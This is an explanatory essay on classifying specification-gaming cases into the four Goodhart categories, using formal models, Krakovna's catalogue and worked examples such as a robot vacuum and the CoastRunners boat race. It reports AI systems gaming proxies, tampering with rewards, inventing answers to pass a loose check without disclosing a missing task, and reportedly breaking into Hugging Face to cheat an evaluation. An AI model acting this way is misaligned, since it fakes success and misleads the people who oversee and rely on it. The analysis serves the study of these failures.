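# Sorting specification-gaming examples into the four Goodhart categories

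## The four Goodhart categories and the catalogue of specification gaming

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people want from it once they optimise for it. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975 while writing about monetary policy, where statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. AI researchers face the same problem when they train systems to score well on a measure. They call one common form of it specification gaming, which is behaviour that satisfies the stated objective without achieving the intended outcome. A public catalogue of such behaviour and a formal taxonomy that splits Goodhart's law into four mechanisms have both existed since 2018. An obvious way to combine them is to assign the catalogued cases to the four mechanisms.

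In *Specification gaming*, an article from the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a teacher who rewards students for doing well on a homework assignment, and a student who copies another's correct answers instead of learning the material. The teacher's goal, written G, is for the student to learn. The mark is the proxy, written M, which is the measure that somebody optimises in place of the goal. In machine learning, the proxy is often a reward, a number that the training program computes from what the system does. Training adjusts the system so that it collects more reward. A trained system's policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions, and is usually a neural network. The student's policy is to copy whenever there is someone to copy from.

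Other proxies serve the same purpose under different names. Evolutionary algorithms use a fitness score to choose which candidates to breed. For today's chatbots and coding assistants, Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, lists user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation, benchmark scores as a proxy for competence and passing unit tests as a proxy for working code. Researchers usually call specification gaming "reward hacking" when the system learns from a reward or is scored by one. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, note that some people reserve "reward hacking" for exploits that arise during training, while others use it for the exploitation of any evaluation function at any time. This section uses the wider sense because it is more convenient here.

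### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Scott Garrabrant proposed the four categories in a forum post in December 2017, noting that there might be more. He and David Manheim then worked them out more formally in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). They define a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation makes the statistical relationship between the proxy and the goal collapse, and they use the term "regulator" for the party who chooses the proxy and optimises by it.

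In regressional Goodhart, the regulator selects for an imperfect proxy and so also selects for its error. In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own action on the world breaks that relationship. In adversarial Goodhart, a second agent with its own goal breaks it.

Garrabrant's running example was basketball. Suppose a coach wants good players and goes by height, which correlates with ability and directly helps.

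- **Regressional:** the best player in the league at the time stood only 6'3" (1.91 m), and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good. Height is a fair guide, but the tallest candidate and the best candidate are different people.
- **Extremal:** Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11" (2.72 m), owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. Nobody could have learned this from watching players of ordinary height.
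- **Causal:** the coach puts the whole team in high-heeled shoes. Everyone is now taller, and the players are slower and hurt their feet.
- **Adversarial:** young players find out that coaches like height, and lie about theirs.

The goal and the proxy, height, are the same in all four cases, so the proxy alone doesn't determine the category. The category depends on how somebody optimised, how far they went, and who else was involved. Manheim and Garrabrant add that the forms often occur together, so a single case can deserve more than one label.

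### The simple models

Manheim and Garrabrant attach a small formal model to each category. A system can be in various states s, such as one player or one design chosen from many. G(s) is how good the state really is, and M(s) is its proxy value. The regulator does not know enough to act on G, so it keeps only the states where M(s) ≥ c, and raising the threshold c means optimising harder.

For regressional Goodhart the model is

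M = G + noise,

where the noise follows a normal distribution. A state with a very high M probably has a high G, but it has probably also had a lucky draw of noise, so on average its G falls short of its M. A worked case gives a feeling for the size of this. If G is also normal, and G and the noise are independent with mean zero and the same spread, then the expected G of a state is exactly half its M. A state that scores 10 is worth about 5, and one that scores 8 about 4. The regulator will be disappointed but should still take the 10. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the effects, since every inexact measure brings it along.

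Extremal Goodhart has two kinds. The first is model insufficiency, where the proxy was too simple an approximation of the goal:

M = G(s) + G′(s).

Here G′ is the error that the simplification introduces. It is small in the ordinary region, where the proxy had worked well, and grows outside it. Suppose the true value of some quantity t is t − t²/100, and all past observations lie between 0 and 5. The squared term never exceeds 0.25 in that range, so an analyst may reasonably drop it and use M = t. If a regulator then pushes t upwards, the true value rises until t reaches 50, then falls, and past 100 it is lower than it was at zero. Manheim and Garrabrant's machine-learning example works the same way. Someone fits a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are tiny in the observed range, and selection then moves to where those terms are large.

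The other kind is regime change. The proxy was right wherever anyone had looked, and the true relation is simply different elsewhere:

G = M + x, where M ≤ a
G = M + y, where M > a.

One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance. Measured speed predicts damage well up to the tolerance and badly above it. Someone sorting examples can distinguish model insufficiency from regime change by asking whether more careful study of the ordinary region could have exposed the error. Under model insufficiency it could in principle, although Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this is hard with a limited range of data. Under regime change it could not.

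Regressional and extremal Goodhart involve only selection, in which the regulator picks among states that exist anyway. Causal Goodhart requires intervention, in which the regulator changes something to raise M. It has three cases, depending on where the regulator intervenes.

With a *shared cause*, some factor X drives both the proxy M and the goal G, and the regulator sets X to its maximum. Both may well improve, but X no longer varies, so any remaining correlation between M and G comes from their error terms. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine two correlated tests and a teacher who trains general test-taking skill. Scores on both tests go up, but one score now predicts the other less well. The result need not be worse than doing nothing, but optimizing the same metric further can become counterproductive.

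With an *intermediary*, X lies on the causal path between the goal and the proxy, and the regulator sets X directly. M and G are then independent of each other. The copied homework is built this way: learning normally produces right answers, right answers produce the mark, and copying supplies the answers without the learning. (There it is the student who intervenes, so a second party is involved as well.)

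In *metric manipulation* the regulator sets M itself and touches nothing else, like a teacher who changes the grades in the book.

A case can be causal without any mistake about the facts. Someone with a good model of wind speeds can still go wrong by building so many windmills that they slow the wind. Nor does a mistake about causes make a case causal. The regulator may have overlooked a cause of the proxy, so that M depends on G plus some X. If the regulator only selects, and X is distributed like the error the regulator had assumed, X acts as additional noise and makes regressional Goodhart worse. If X is distributed differently, the case is one of model insufficiency, and if X contains some nonlinearity, it is a regime change. Manheim and Garrabrant count all of these as non-causal effects in causal systems. This rule matters a lot for sorting, because almost any case of specification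 gaming can be described as someone misunderstanding what causes what.

Adversarial Goodhart is less tidy. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it by whether the regulator's own incentive set the agent in motion. Where it did, they speak of a cobra effect, after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. Where it did not, they speak of adversarial misalignment: the agent has its own aims, knows which metric the regulator will select on, and exploits that knowledge. Their model for this is

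M_R = G_R + X
M_A = G_A · X,

with R for the regulator and A for the agent. The agent moves first and favours states where the product of G_A and X is high. Taken over all states, this tells you nothing about G_A, because a high product can come from a high G_A with a positive X or from a low G_A with a negative one. But the regulator then selects for high M_R, which favours states with a high X, and among those a high product does mean a high G_A. The regulator's own selection finishes the agent's work.

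In this model, the agent separates the proxy from the goal through the same mechanisms as the other three categories, by creating an extremal effect, worsening the regressional effect that is always present, or intervening causally. "Adversarial" therefore identifies who caused the failure, while the other three labels describe how it happened. The label also depends on who counts as the regulator. A teacher who changes grades is manipulating a metric if the marks are the teacher's own instrument, but Manheim and Garrabrant note that the case is different if the teacher is an agent under someone else's regulation.

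### Is regressional Goodhart a Goodhart effect?

The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* raised three early objections to the taxonomy. First, the adversarial category seems too broad. Second, that category relies on the notion of an agent while the others have statistical definitions, so it is hard to show that the four categories cover every case without overlapping. The critic has more or less accepted this. Third, the critic thinks regressional Goodhart is not Goodhart's law at all.

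The argument for the last point starts with a proxy that correlates imperfectly with the goal, where more of the proxy always means more of the goal on average and none of the other three mechanisms is at work. Height in the plain basketball example is such a proxy, since a seven-footer is on average a better player than someone who is 6'3". Optimising for height will not find the best player, but only because ability could not be measured perfectly, which everyone knew before they had heard of Goodhart. The law as usually stated holds that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. Height was a decent, imperfect measure before it became a target, and it is equally decent at the upper end.

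This is hard to answer under Manheim and Garrabrant's own definition, which requires the statistical relationship to collapse. In M = G + noise, the expected goal for a given proxy value is the same however hard the regulator selects. The correlation does fall among the states that survive selection, which the critic concedes while doubting that Garrabrant had it in mind. In the worked case above, with equal spreads, the correlation between M and G drops from about 0.71 over all states to about 0.30 among the top one per cent by proxy value. It drops because the selected states have similar values of M, but a regulator who looked only at those states might conclude that the proxy had stopped working.

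The critic would keep the regressional category if the definition of Goodhart's law were widened to cover any failure to optimise a goal through an imperfect proxy, and drop it if the law covered only failures beyond the irreducible error that comes from imperfect correlation. The critic prefers the narrower definition because "Goodhart" suggests that something unexpected went wrong, but allows that people tend to underestimate how far even highly correlated quantities diverge at the extremes. The regressional category would be sensible if it were explicitly about that surprise.

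One commenter, apparently Manheim since he mentions "the paper I wrote with Scott", responds to the criticism of the regressional category by pointing to other work rather than defending the category directly. He says the 2018 paper draws the connection to diverging tails more clearly, and that his later posts on selection and control might clarify the boundary between regressional and extremal. He concedes more about the adversarial category, saying the paper had acknowledged that it was less clear than the others and needed work. He also cites a claim from a later paper of his that all multi-agent failures are really single-agent failure modes caused by misaligned goals or coordination failures. This fits the reading that "adversarial" describes who is involved in a failure rather than how it happens.

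So the objection more or less holds as a point about the word, but the phenomenon is real. Someone sorting cases can keep the category if they use it to name an expected shortfall. It would be a mistake to make it the default for any case with an imperfect proxy, since every proxy is imperfect.

### The catalogue

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, published her list of examples in April 2018 and announced it in a post called *Specification gaming examples in AI*. Several people, including Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson and Alex Irpan, had been keeping their own lists. Krakovna merged these into one spreadsheet and added a form where anyone could submit more. She puts the entries into a common format, shortens some of the summaries, and decides which submissions fit the definition. The list started with 30 examples and had around 60 by the time of the DeepMind article two years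 later.

An undated copy of the *Specification Gaming Examples* spreadsheet in a public code repository has 62 entries, though the live list may have grown since. The oldest cases in the copy concern Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s that won a fleet-building game two years running by exploiting loopholes in the rules, for instance by spending its budget on a huge number of stationary, defenceless ships. The newest, from 2021, is a simulated running creature that was trained for maximum forward velocity and set off an overflow error in the physics simulator. Other entries include evolved creatures, Atari players, robot arms and a few commercial video games.

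Each entry has a title, a description of a sentence or two, the authors and original source, a credit for whoever found it, and sometimes a video or image. The sources vary in quality. Many entries go back to a published paper, but one is based on a Hacker News comment and another on a tweet by someone who had connected a neural network to a robot vacuum cleaner. The vacuum cleaner was rewarded for speed and penalized for hitting its bumper sensors, and it learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on the back.

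Krakovna restricted the list to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". Cases of pure regressional Goodhart should rarely meet this criterion, because they produce suboptimal solutions almost by definition: the regulator picks something good that is less good than it looked. If someone labels many of the catalogue's examples as regressional, they have probably used the label for imperfect proxies in general. A scarcity of regressional cases in the catalogue would not be evidence that the effect is rare in machine learning.

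The filter can be hard to apply in practice. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum in their article. One end is a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to flip the block over instead of stacking it. The other end is Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished human experts and turned out to be pivotal. They admit that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. The catalogue itself has one or two borderline entries. In one, an agent made a key reappear in the game Montezuma's Revenge, which the game's makers may have intended, according to a note beside the entry.

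The article also groups cases by cause, but these groups do not match the four Goodhart categories. The causes include rewards for intermediate steps that change which behaviour is best, incomplete descriptions of the desired outcome, errors in a reward learned from human feedback, bugs in a simulator, and tampering with the reward itself. This grouping helps designers check for mistakes, but the same cause can lead to different Goodhart effects. For example, a reward learned from human judgements might be slightly noisy everywhere, or accurate on familiar behaviour and very wrong on unfamiliar behaviour.

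In goal misgeneralisation, a related kind of failure, a system learns the wrong goal even though the specification rewarded only intended behaviour. DeepMind (2022) collects examples in a separate spreadsheet. They fall outside the sorting because the proxy does not cause these failures.

The catalogue is also now a record of an earlier period. Rogero, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a progression from simple exploits like those in Krakovna's list to deliberate cheating on tests, and then to the coordinated cyberattacks of July 2026. In those attacks, OpenAI models broke into the model repository Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on an evaluation. Researchers have also begun to produce cases on purpose. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings in which a language model can score highly by doing something unintended, and every frontier model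 they tested did so at least some of the time in most of them. In one setting, the model has to save answers to a set of tasks, but the file describing one task is empty. According to the prompt, a loose automatic check will look for an answer to every task in the right format. If the model invents an answer that passes and does not mention the missing description, the researchers count this as gaming.

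### What the entries leave out

Planted cases like the one with the empty file are easier to sort because the experimenters wrote down both what they wanted and what they measured. The catalogue's entries mostly describe behaviour. Its entry on a boat-racing game, probably the most famous case in it, is a single clause about an agent that circles and hits the same targets instead of finishing the race, with no mention of the agent's reward. Only two of the 62 entries give the evaluation metric under its own label. Both concern GenProg, a program that repairs other programs. In one of them, the metric was whether a sorting routine's output was in sorted order, and GenProg made the routine always output an empty list.

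Even entries that give the proxy rarely record how it related to the goal beforehand, and the category definitions depend on that relationship. To call a case extremal, you need to know that the proxy was a good guide in some ordinary region and that the system left that region. A reader can work this out for the vacuum cleaner, since a silent bumper did mean no collision as long as the machine drove forwards. Another entry describes an agent in a Sonic game that slipped through the walls of a level, moved right and got a higher score. A reader would have to check the original source, which may not have the answer, to find out whether moving right had been a good sign of skilful play or was only convenient to measure. The planted cases are not much better, because nobody had relied on the loose format check before the experiment, so there is hardly an earlier relationship to compare with.

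People sort examples into the four categories because each category is supposed to need a different remedy: a better-correlated proxy for regressional cases, a limit on how far to optimise for extremal ones, a check on what causes what for causal ones, and perhaps secrecy about the proxy for adversarial ones. If so, a designer who relies on a wrong label will try to fix the wrong problem.

A second reason for sorting the examples comes from the critic of the regressional category. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* ends by proposing a simple project of sorting a collection of examples into the taxonomy. It suggests Krakovna's list first, then Wikipedia's human examples of perverse incentives and the examples in a paper on mesa-optimisation (where a trained system is itself an optimiser with its own objective). The critic was more interested in the taxonomy than in the examples. If many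 documented cases fit none of the four categories, or fit two equally well, that would be a reason to redraw the categories.

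## How to sort a single case

Catalogue entries leave out so much that the sorter has to start by reconstructing some of the case. The sorter can then ask whether the failure needed an intervention, what happened to the goal when the proxy got very high, and whether a second party had a goal of its own. The question about intervention should come first, because regressional and extremal Goodhart describe only selection.

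### What to write down first

The robot vacuum cleaner in Krakovna's list is a good practice case because its short description contains nearly everything a sorter needs. The sorter should write down five things before choosing a category.

1. The goal, in words that do not mention the measure. The owner presumably wanted a machine that gets around quickly without bumping into things.
2. The proxy, as the training program computed it. This was speed, with a penalty for hitting the bumper sensors.
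3. Who optimised, and how. The owner did, through a learning program that reinforced whatever driving scored well.
4. The ordinary region. As long as the machine drove forwards, a silent bumper meant no collision.
5. What the behaviour changed. The machine changed its direction of travel. It left the sensors and the calculation of the reward alone.

It is better to state the goal as the designer would have before learning of the exploit. People who already know about an exploit are tempted to write a goal that specifically rules it out, such as "drive without hitting anything with the rear end", which makes the proxy look like a worse choice than it was.

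The ordinary region is usually the hardest item to fill in. The sorter often has to guess, which is fine if they label it as a guess. Sometimes there was no ordinary region, because the proxy had never been a good guide to anything. In that case there was no relationship to collapse, and "bad proxy" is a more accurate label than any of the four categories.

### Would the failure survive sampling?

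Garrabrant's test for causal Goodhart is whether the problem goes away when you sample a world that happens to have a high proxy value, instead of acting to make the value high. A scout who picks tall players from the general population avoids the high-heels problem. In the homework case, if nobody in the class cared about marks or copied, the students with the best marks would mostly be the ones who had learned the most. The failure would disappear, so the case is causal.

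In the notation of causal inference, the test compares two averages:

E[G | M = m] and E[G | do(M = m)].

The test compares two averages of the goal value at a given proxy value m. The first is over cases that happen to have proxy value m, and the second is over cases where someone pushed the proxy to m by the route they actually took. If the first average is good at high values of m and the second is bad, the failure is causal. If the first is already disappointing, sampling would have had the same problem, and the failure is regressional or extremal.

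The causal category is sometimes easy to rule out. For example, if a company chooses among finished programs by their scores on a fixed test, any failure is not causal, because choosing a program does not change it.

Suppose the untrained vacuum cleaner drives around at random for a day, and somebody keeps the fast stretches during which no bumper sensor fired. In many of these, the machine will be reversing into furniture. The failure appears even when somebody only selects from random driving, so it isn't causal.

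The answer depends on the population, though. If all the recorded driving came from a person who steered the machine forwards, the fast and silent stretches would be good ones, and the trouble would start only when the learning program put the machine into reverse. The case would then be causal by the same test. This fits Manheim and Garrabrant's rule that a mistake about causes makes a case causal only under intervention.

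The sorter should write down which population they imagined sampling from. A reasonable default is the range of behavior the system could have produced before any training on the proxy, because that is where learning starts. But an untrained policy can occasionally produce almost any exploit, and in a large enough sample that exploit will have the top proxy score. With no limit on sample size, this default would leave no cases involving trained agents in the causal category.

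The note on what the behaviour changed can settle such cases. If the behaviour altered something on the path from the goal to the proxy, such as the answers on the page or the record of the score, the case counts as causal. If it left that path unchanged and only took the system into unfamiliar conditions, as with the vacuum cleaner, the next test applies. This rule is a convention, but it keeps the labels consistent across cases.

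### What happens to the goal at the top?

The next question is whether the regulator should still want the highest proxy value available. If the top scorer disappoints but is still the best bet, the case is regressional. If the goal is met less well as the proxy gets very high, the case is probably extremal. Two numerical examples show both how different and how similar these cases can look.

Suppose a regulator draws n designs at random and takes the one with the highest M. In the regressional example, G and the noise are independent, each follows a standard normal distribution (mean zero, standard deviation one), and M is their sum. There is no exact formula for how high the best of n normal draws will be on average. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give the approximation

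(0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

for standard normal draws, which comes to 3.24 when n is 1,000. Here M has a standard deviation of √2, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page by Gwern Branwen, explains that one can simply multiply by it. The winner's expected M is therefore 3.24 × √2, or about 4.58. Its expected G is half of that, about 2.29. A regulator who could see G directly would have found a design worth 3.24.

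In the regime-change example, M is standard normal, and G equals M when M is at most 3 and M − 6 when M is above 3. The winner's expected G is its expected M minus 6 times the probability that its M is above 3. That probability is 0.135 per cent for a single draw, 1.3 per cent for the winner among ten designs, and 74 per cent for the winner among 1,000. The winner's expected G is therefore 1.54 − 0.08 = 1.46 with ten designs and 3.24 − 4.45, or about −1.2, with 1,000.

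| Designs drawn | Regressional: winner's M | Regressional: expected G | Regime change: winner's M | Regime change: expected G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 1.46 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 1.75 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 | −1.20 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 | −2.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 | −1.14 |

With ten designs, the regulator in the regime-change example is better off, because the proxy there is perfect in its ordinary region. With 100 designs, the two are nearly level. (The best search size in the regime-change example is around 50 designs, with an expected G of about 1.86.) Nobody could use a small search to tell the categories apart, which is one reason extremal failures surprise people.

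In the last row, the expected G in the regime-change example is higher at a million designs than at 10,000, because more M still means more G within the new regime. Someone who looked only at very hard searches would see the goal rising with the proxy and might wrongly call the case regressional. The comparison has to include the ordinary region, where lighter searches gave much better results.

For the vacuum cleaner, the goal clearly falls. Once the machine is in reverse, a higher speed earns more reward and brings harder collisions. No amount of data on forward driving would have exposed this, so the kind of extremal Goodhart is regime change. (A glance at the back of the machine might have.)

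### A falling goal is not always extremal

The test has a weakness, because noise alone can make the goal fall. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), a forum post about the regressional case, keeps the model in which M is G plus an independent error but varies the error's distribution. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the expected goal rises in a straight line with the proxy. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning roughly that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution, the expected goal can rise at first and then fall back to its average without optimisation.

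If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, a design with a very high M is most likely fairly good and also has a fairly lucky error, since an extreme amount of either would be too improbable. If the error is heavy-tailed and the goal has a lighter tail, a very high M most likely comes from one extreme error, so the top scorers are ordinary designs with extreme errors.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, state this as a theorem. The error has to be subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. Its tail also has to be heavier than the goal's by more than a linear factor. Then

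E[G | M ≥ t] → E[G] as t → ∞.

They also prove that the left-hand side grows without bound if the error is light-tailed (its tail falls off faster than any exponential) and G has no upper limit.

Rare glitches are enough to imitate the effect over a realistic range. If one design in a thousand in the regressional example has a measurement glitch that raises the standard deviation of its error from 1 to 100, the expected G for the best of 100 designs is about 1.7, only slightly less than before. For the best of 1,000 it is about 1.4, and for the best of 10,000 it is close to zero, because the winner is almost always a glitch. The designs and the way the proxy relates to them have not changed.

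*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical sequel to the forum post, gives a short proof that part of the test still works. If the error is independent, the optimised choice is never worse on average than a random one. When the error is fixed at some value x, the condition M ≥ t only requires that G ≥ t − x, and the average of G above a cutoff can't be lower than its overall average. This is true for every x, so it is also true when the error varies. If optimisation leaves the goal below its unoptimised average, independent error can't be the whole explanation.

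The proof requires the error to be independent of G. The sequel also constructs a case where the error averages zero for every value of G, yet the optimised choice is still worse than a random one. This can happen when errors vary much more for bad designs than for good ones, so that bad designs get most of the highest scores. Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model rules this out because its noise has the same distribution everywhere.

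It is doubtful that independence often holds outside the theorems. Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to fail in practice. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* finds the assumption implausible, because people usually worry about Goodhart's law where a proxy behaves differently in different domains. Smiles on human-looking faces normally indicate happy humans, but they wouldn't in a world with far more inanimate copies of humans than real ones. Such a change in what a proxy indicates is extremal Goodhart, which suggests that the heavy-tailed regressional case may be less common among real exploits than the theorems make it look.

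A goal that still rises at the top of the range suggests regressional Goodhart, provided the sorter has also checked the ordinary region. A goal that falls but stays above its unoptimised average could be regressional or extremal, and looking at the top scorers individually can help decide. If they share nothing but luck, noise is the likelier explanation, but if they all do the same strange thing, the case is probably extremal. A goal below its unoptimised average is good evidence against plain regressional Goodhart.

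A documented case is usually a single outcome, not an average, so we have to allow for luck. In the regressional example, a winner with an M of 4.58 has a G below zero less than once in a thousand times. With an M of 2.18, the expected winner of a search through ten designs, G is below zero about 6 per cent of the time. A terrible result is therefore much stronger evidence against a regressional explanation after a hard search than after a light one. If the developers saved several versions of the system during training, comparing them gives even better evidence.

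### Is there a second party?

The adversarial label requires somebody other than the regulator who had their own goal and acted on their knowledge of the proxy. One way to check is to ask whether anyone would act differently if the regulator announced a new proxy. Young players who lie about their height would start lying about the new measure instead, whereas Robert Wadlow's height would not change.

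A trained policy is awkward here. It would also behave differently under a new proxy, but only after the regulator had retrained it, and people disagree about whether such a policy has a goal of its own. For a first sorting it is safer to reserve the label for parties who wanted something before the regulator's proxy came along. Manheim and Garrabrant give some support to this reading. Their model of the cobra effect is

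G_after = G_before + M_R,

where M_R is the regulator's metric and the other two terms are the agent's goal before and after the regulator offers an incentive. The incentive is an addition to something the agent already wanted. On this reading the vacuum cleaner involves no second party.

An adversarial case should also carry a second label for how the agent broke the proxy. The copied homework, for example, is both adversarial and causal. Manheim and Garrabrant divide even the cobra effect this way. In their normal cobra effect, the agent finds a cause of the metric that the regulator had not observed or had assumed to be constant, and changes it. In their non-causal cobra effect, the agent only applies selection pressure, which produces an extremal effect or makes a regressional one worse.

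### Several labels, and which one matters most

A case can carry several labels, but the sorter should say which mechanism caused most of the shortfall. The sorter can judge this by imagining the case with one mechanism removed at a time and asking how much of the shortfall would remain.

Combining the two worked examples gives a case that fits two categories. Let each design have an underlying quality T, and let the proxy M be T plus noise, with both standard normal. The goal G equals T when M is at most 4.24, and T − 6 above that. The best of 1,000 designs by M then has an expected M of 4.58 and an expected G of about −2.15, so G falls short of M by roughly 6.74. Noise accounts for 2.29 of this shortfall and the change of regime for the other 4.45. The regressional and extremal labels are both correct, but about two thirds of the shortfall is extremal. A less noisy proxy would have removed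 the smaller part, and the regulator would have done more good by stopping the search earlier.

Real entries don't come with numbers like these, so the judgement has to be cruder. It is usually enough to ask whether the behaviour would still have looked like a clear hack without a given mechanism. If it would, that mechanism doesn't need to be listed. Regressional Goodhart rarely needs listing for this reason. When one label names a mechanism and the other is "adversarial", the damage can't be divided between them, because the agent caused it through the mechanism.

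A finished verdict can be short and still let another sorter see where to disagree. For the vacuum cleaner, it might read: "This is extremal Goodhart, by regime change. The imagined population is random driving. There is no second party. I inferred the ordinary region from the description."

### Krakovna and Kumar's rules

*Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* (Krakovna and Kumar, 2019) contains the main existing set of rules for this kind of sorting. Those rules sort a case by where the error arose between the designer's wishes and the system's behaviour, whereas the tests above sort it by what happened to the goal.

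They start from an older scheme with three descriptions of a system's objective, called the ideal, design and revealed specifications. To separate the Goodhart categories they add two more, the model and implementation specifications. In order, the five levels are:

- **Ideal:** a perfect description of what the designer wants.
- **Model:** the best proxy that the chosen formalism allows, for example the reward function over a given set of states that best captures the designer's preferences.
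- **Design:** the objective that the designer actually states.
- **Implementation:** a version that a computer can execute, including the code of the agent and its environment.
- **Revealed:** the objective that an observer would infer from the system's behaviour.

Each gap between neighbouring levels has its own kind of problem, and three of the four gaps have a Goodhart category.

| Gap | Kind of problem | Category |
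|---|---|---|
| Ideal to model | Choosing a formalism that is tractable but expressive enough | Regressional |
| Model to design | Specification gaming and side effects | Extremal |
| Design to implementation | Tampering | Causal |
| Implementation to revealed | Robustness problems, such as unsafe exploration | None |

Cases in the regressional row arise because even the best proxy in a limited formalism usually has its maximum in a slightly different place from the goal, so an agent that maximises the proxy misses the goal's maximum. In the extremal row, the designer could have chosen a better proxy within the formalism, and the stated proxy agrees with the goal under normal circumstances but not where the proxy is highest. Tampering is causal because the agent changes something that affects the proxy without going through the goal.

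Krakovna and Kumar also match remedies to the gaps. For extremal problems, they list methods that make the agent follow the proxy less literally, such as quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random from the better-scoring options instead of always taking the best. For tampering, they list methods that change the causal structure so that the agent has no incentive to tamper.

Their verdicts on particular cases are brief:

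- The agent in the boat-racing game circles instead of finishing: extremal, by regime change.
- An agent breaks a vase because its reward is indifferent to vases: extremal, by model insufficiency.
- An agent in the Rocks & Diamonds environment, which should deliver diamonds, changes the reward function so that rocks count: causal.

The classification of the vase case fits Manheim and Garrabrant's algebra, because the proxy omits a term that was small or constant in the ordinary region. It fits less well with the idea that careful study of that region could have exposed the error. If no vase ever broke there, the data would include no broken vases, and the designer would have had to think of that possibility unprompted.

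Krakovna and Kumar treat mesa-optimisation (an optimiser inside the trained system) as a robustness problem. It can arise during learning even when the implementation matches the ideal specification, so it doesn't require any of the earlier gaps. Viewed one level down, as a problem of specifying the inner optimiser's objective, they think it can take any of the four forms. It is regressional if the inner objective only approximates the outer one, and extremal if pursuing the inner objective serves the outer one only as a side effect. It is causal if the inner optimiser serves the outer objective as a means to its own, and adversarial if it does so deceptively.

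### Selection and control

Krakovna and Kumar connect their scheme to a distinction from another 2019 forum post, Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control*, which argues that people use "optimiser" for two rather different things. A selection process tries options, gets a score for each and outputs one at the end. Demski's standard example is simulated annealing, a search algorithm that repeatedly constructs a candidate and gets feedback on it. Trying one option doesn't make the others better or worse, and only the final output matters.

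A control process is more like a heat-seeking missile. It follows one path, each steering decision affects which decisions are available later, and the full result is known only when it is too late to change anything. We can judge how well a selection process did by comparing its output with a randomly chosen option, but to judge a missile this way we would have to imagine the paths it did not take.

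According to Krakovna and Kumar, a selection process generates the design specification and a control process generates the revealed specification. Errors made in producing the design specification are then difficulties with selection, where regressional and extremal Goodhart matter more. Errors made after that are difficulties with control, where causal Goodhart matters more. This is plausible, since a controller can't sample a high-proxy outcome without steering towards it, so anything it does to the proxy is an intervention.

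Demski's own discussion shows that the line between selection and control is harder to draw than this suggests. A chess program is a controller because it has to play each game well move by move, but it chooses its moves by searching through many possibilities, which is selection. People also use search to design controllers, for instance when they train a neural network in a simulator to steer a robot. Specification gaming by trained agents usually has this second structure, in which the training program selects among policies and the selected policy then controls the game or the robot.

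Demski tries several sharper definitions of selection and control. He thinks the best is that selection resembles an offline algorithm, where only the end result counts, while control resembles an online algorithm, where every result along the way counts. But evolution, which he regards as obviously a selection process, looks more like an online algorithm. He ends by considering that selection and control may be two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of object, and that game-playing systems may be best viewed both ways. He says he is probably still somewhat confused.

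The same exploit can look extremal if you treat the training program as the optimiser and causal if you treat the policy as the optimiser, and neither label is a mistake. The note on who optimised should therefore identify which of the two is meant.

### Where the rules are uncertain

Krakovna and Kumar are not sure that the model specification separates regressional from extremal Goodhart. A poor formalism could depart systematically from the designer's wishes, which would produce an extremal effect in the gap where they place regressional effects.

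The vacuum cleaner's category can depend on which inputs the reward could use. If it could use the direction of travel, the best available proxy would have penalised reversing. The owner failed to state that proxy, so the error lies between model and design, and the rules make the case extremal. If the reward could use only the speed and the front bumpers, no proxy in that formalism could distinguish safe driving from reversing into a table. The error then lies between ideal and model, and the rules make the case regressional, even though the machine behaves the same way and hits the same furniture. Few catalogue entries record what the formalism allowed, so sorting by the effect on the goal will usually be more reliable at this boundary.

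They are also unsure where adversarial Goodhart belongs. An adversary can use any of the other three effects, so it seems to them that adversarial Goodhart can happen anywhere between the ideal and the implementation specification, rather than in one particular gap.

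## Agents that circle for points: the boat race and similar cases

Krakovna and Kumar are probably right to call the boat race extremal, but there is also a decent case for a causal label, which the published facts don't quite rule out.

### What the boat did

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent they had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Most people would say the goal is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game gives no points for progress around the course. Players score by hitting targets laid out along the route. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect how well a player raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

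The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep knocking over the same three targets, timing its movement to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. On average it scored 20 per cent more than human players. According to OpenAI, nobody could have scored as much by completing the course normally.

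Most of the facts needed to sort the boat race are easy to record. The goal is a fast finish, the proxy is the game's score, and OpenAI used a training program to optimise that score. The agent changed only the boat's path. It did not alter the score counter, and the targets reappear under the game's own rules.

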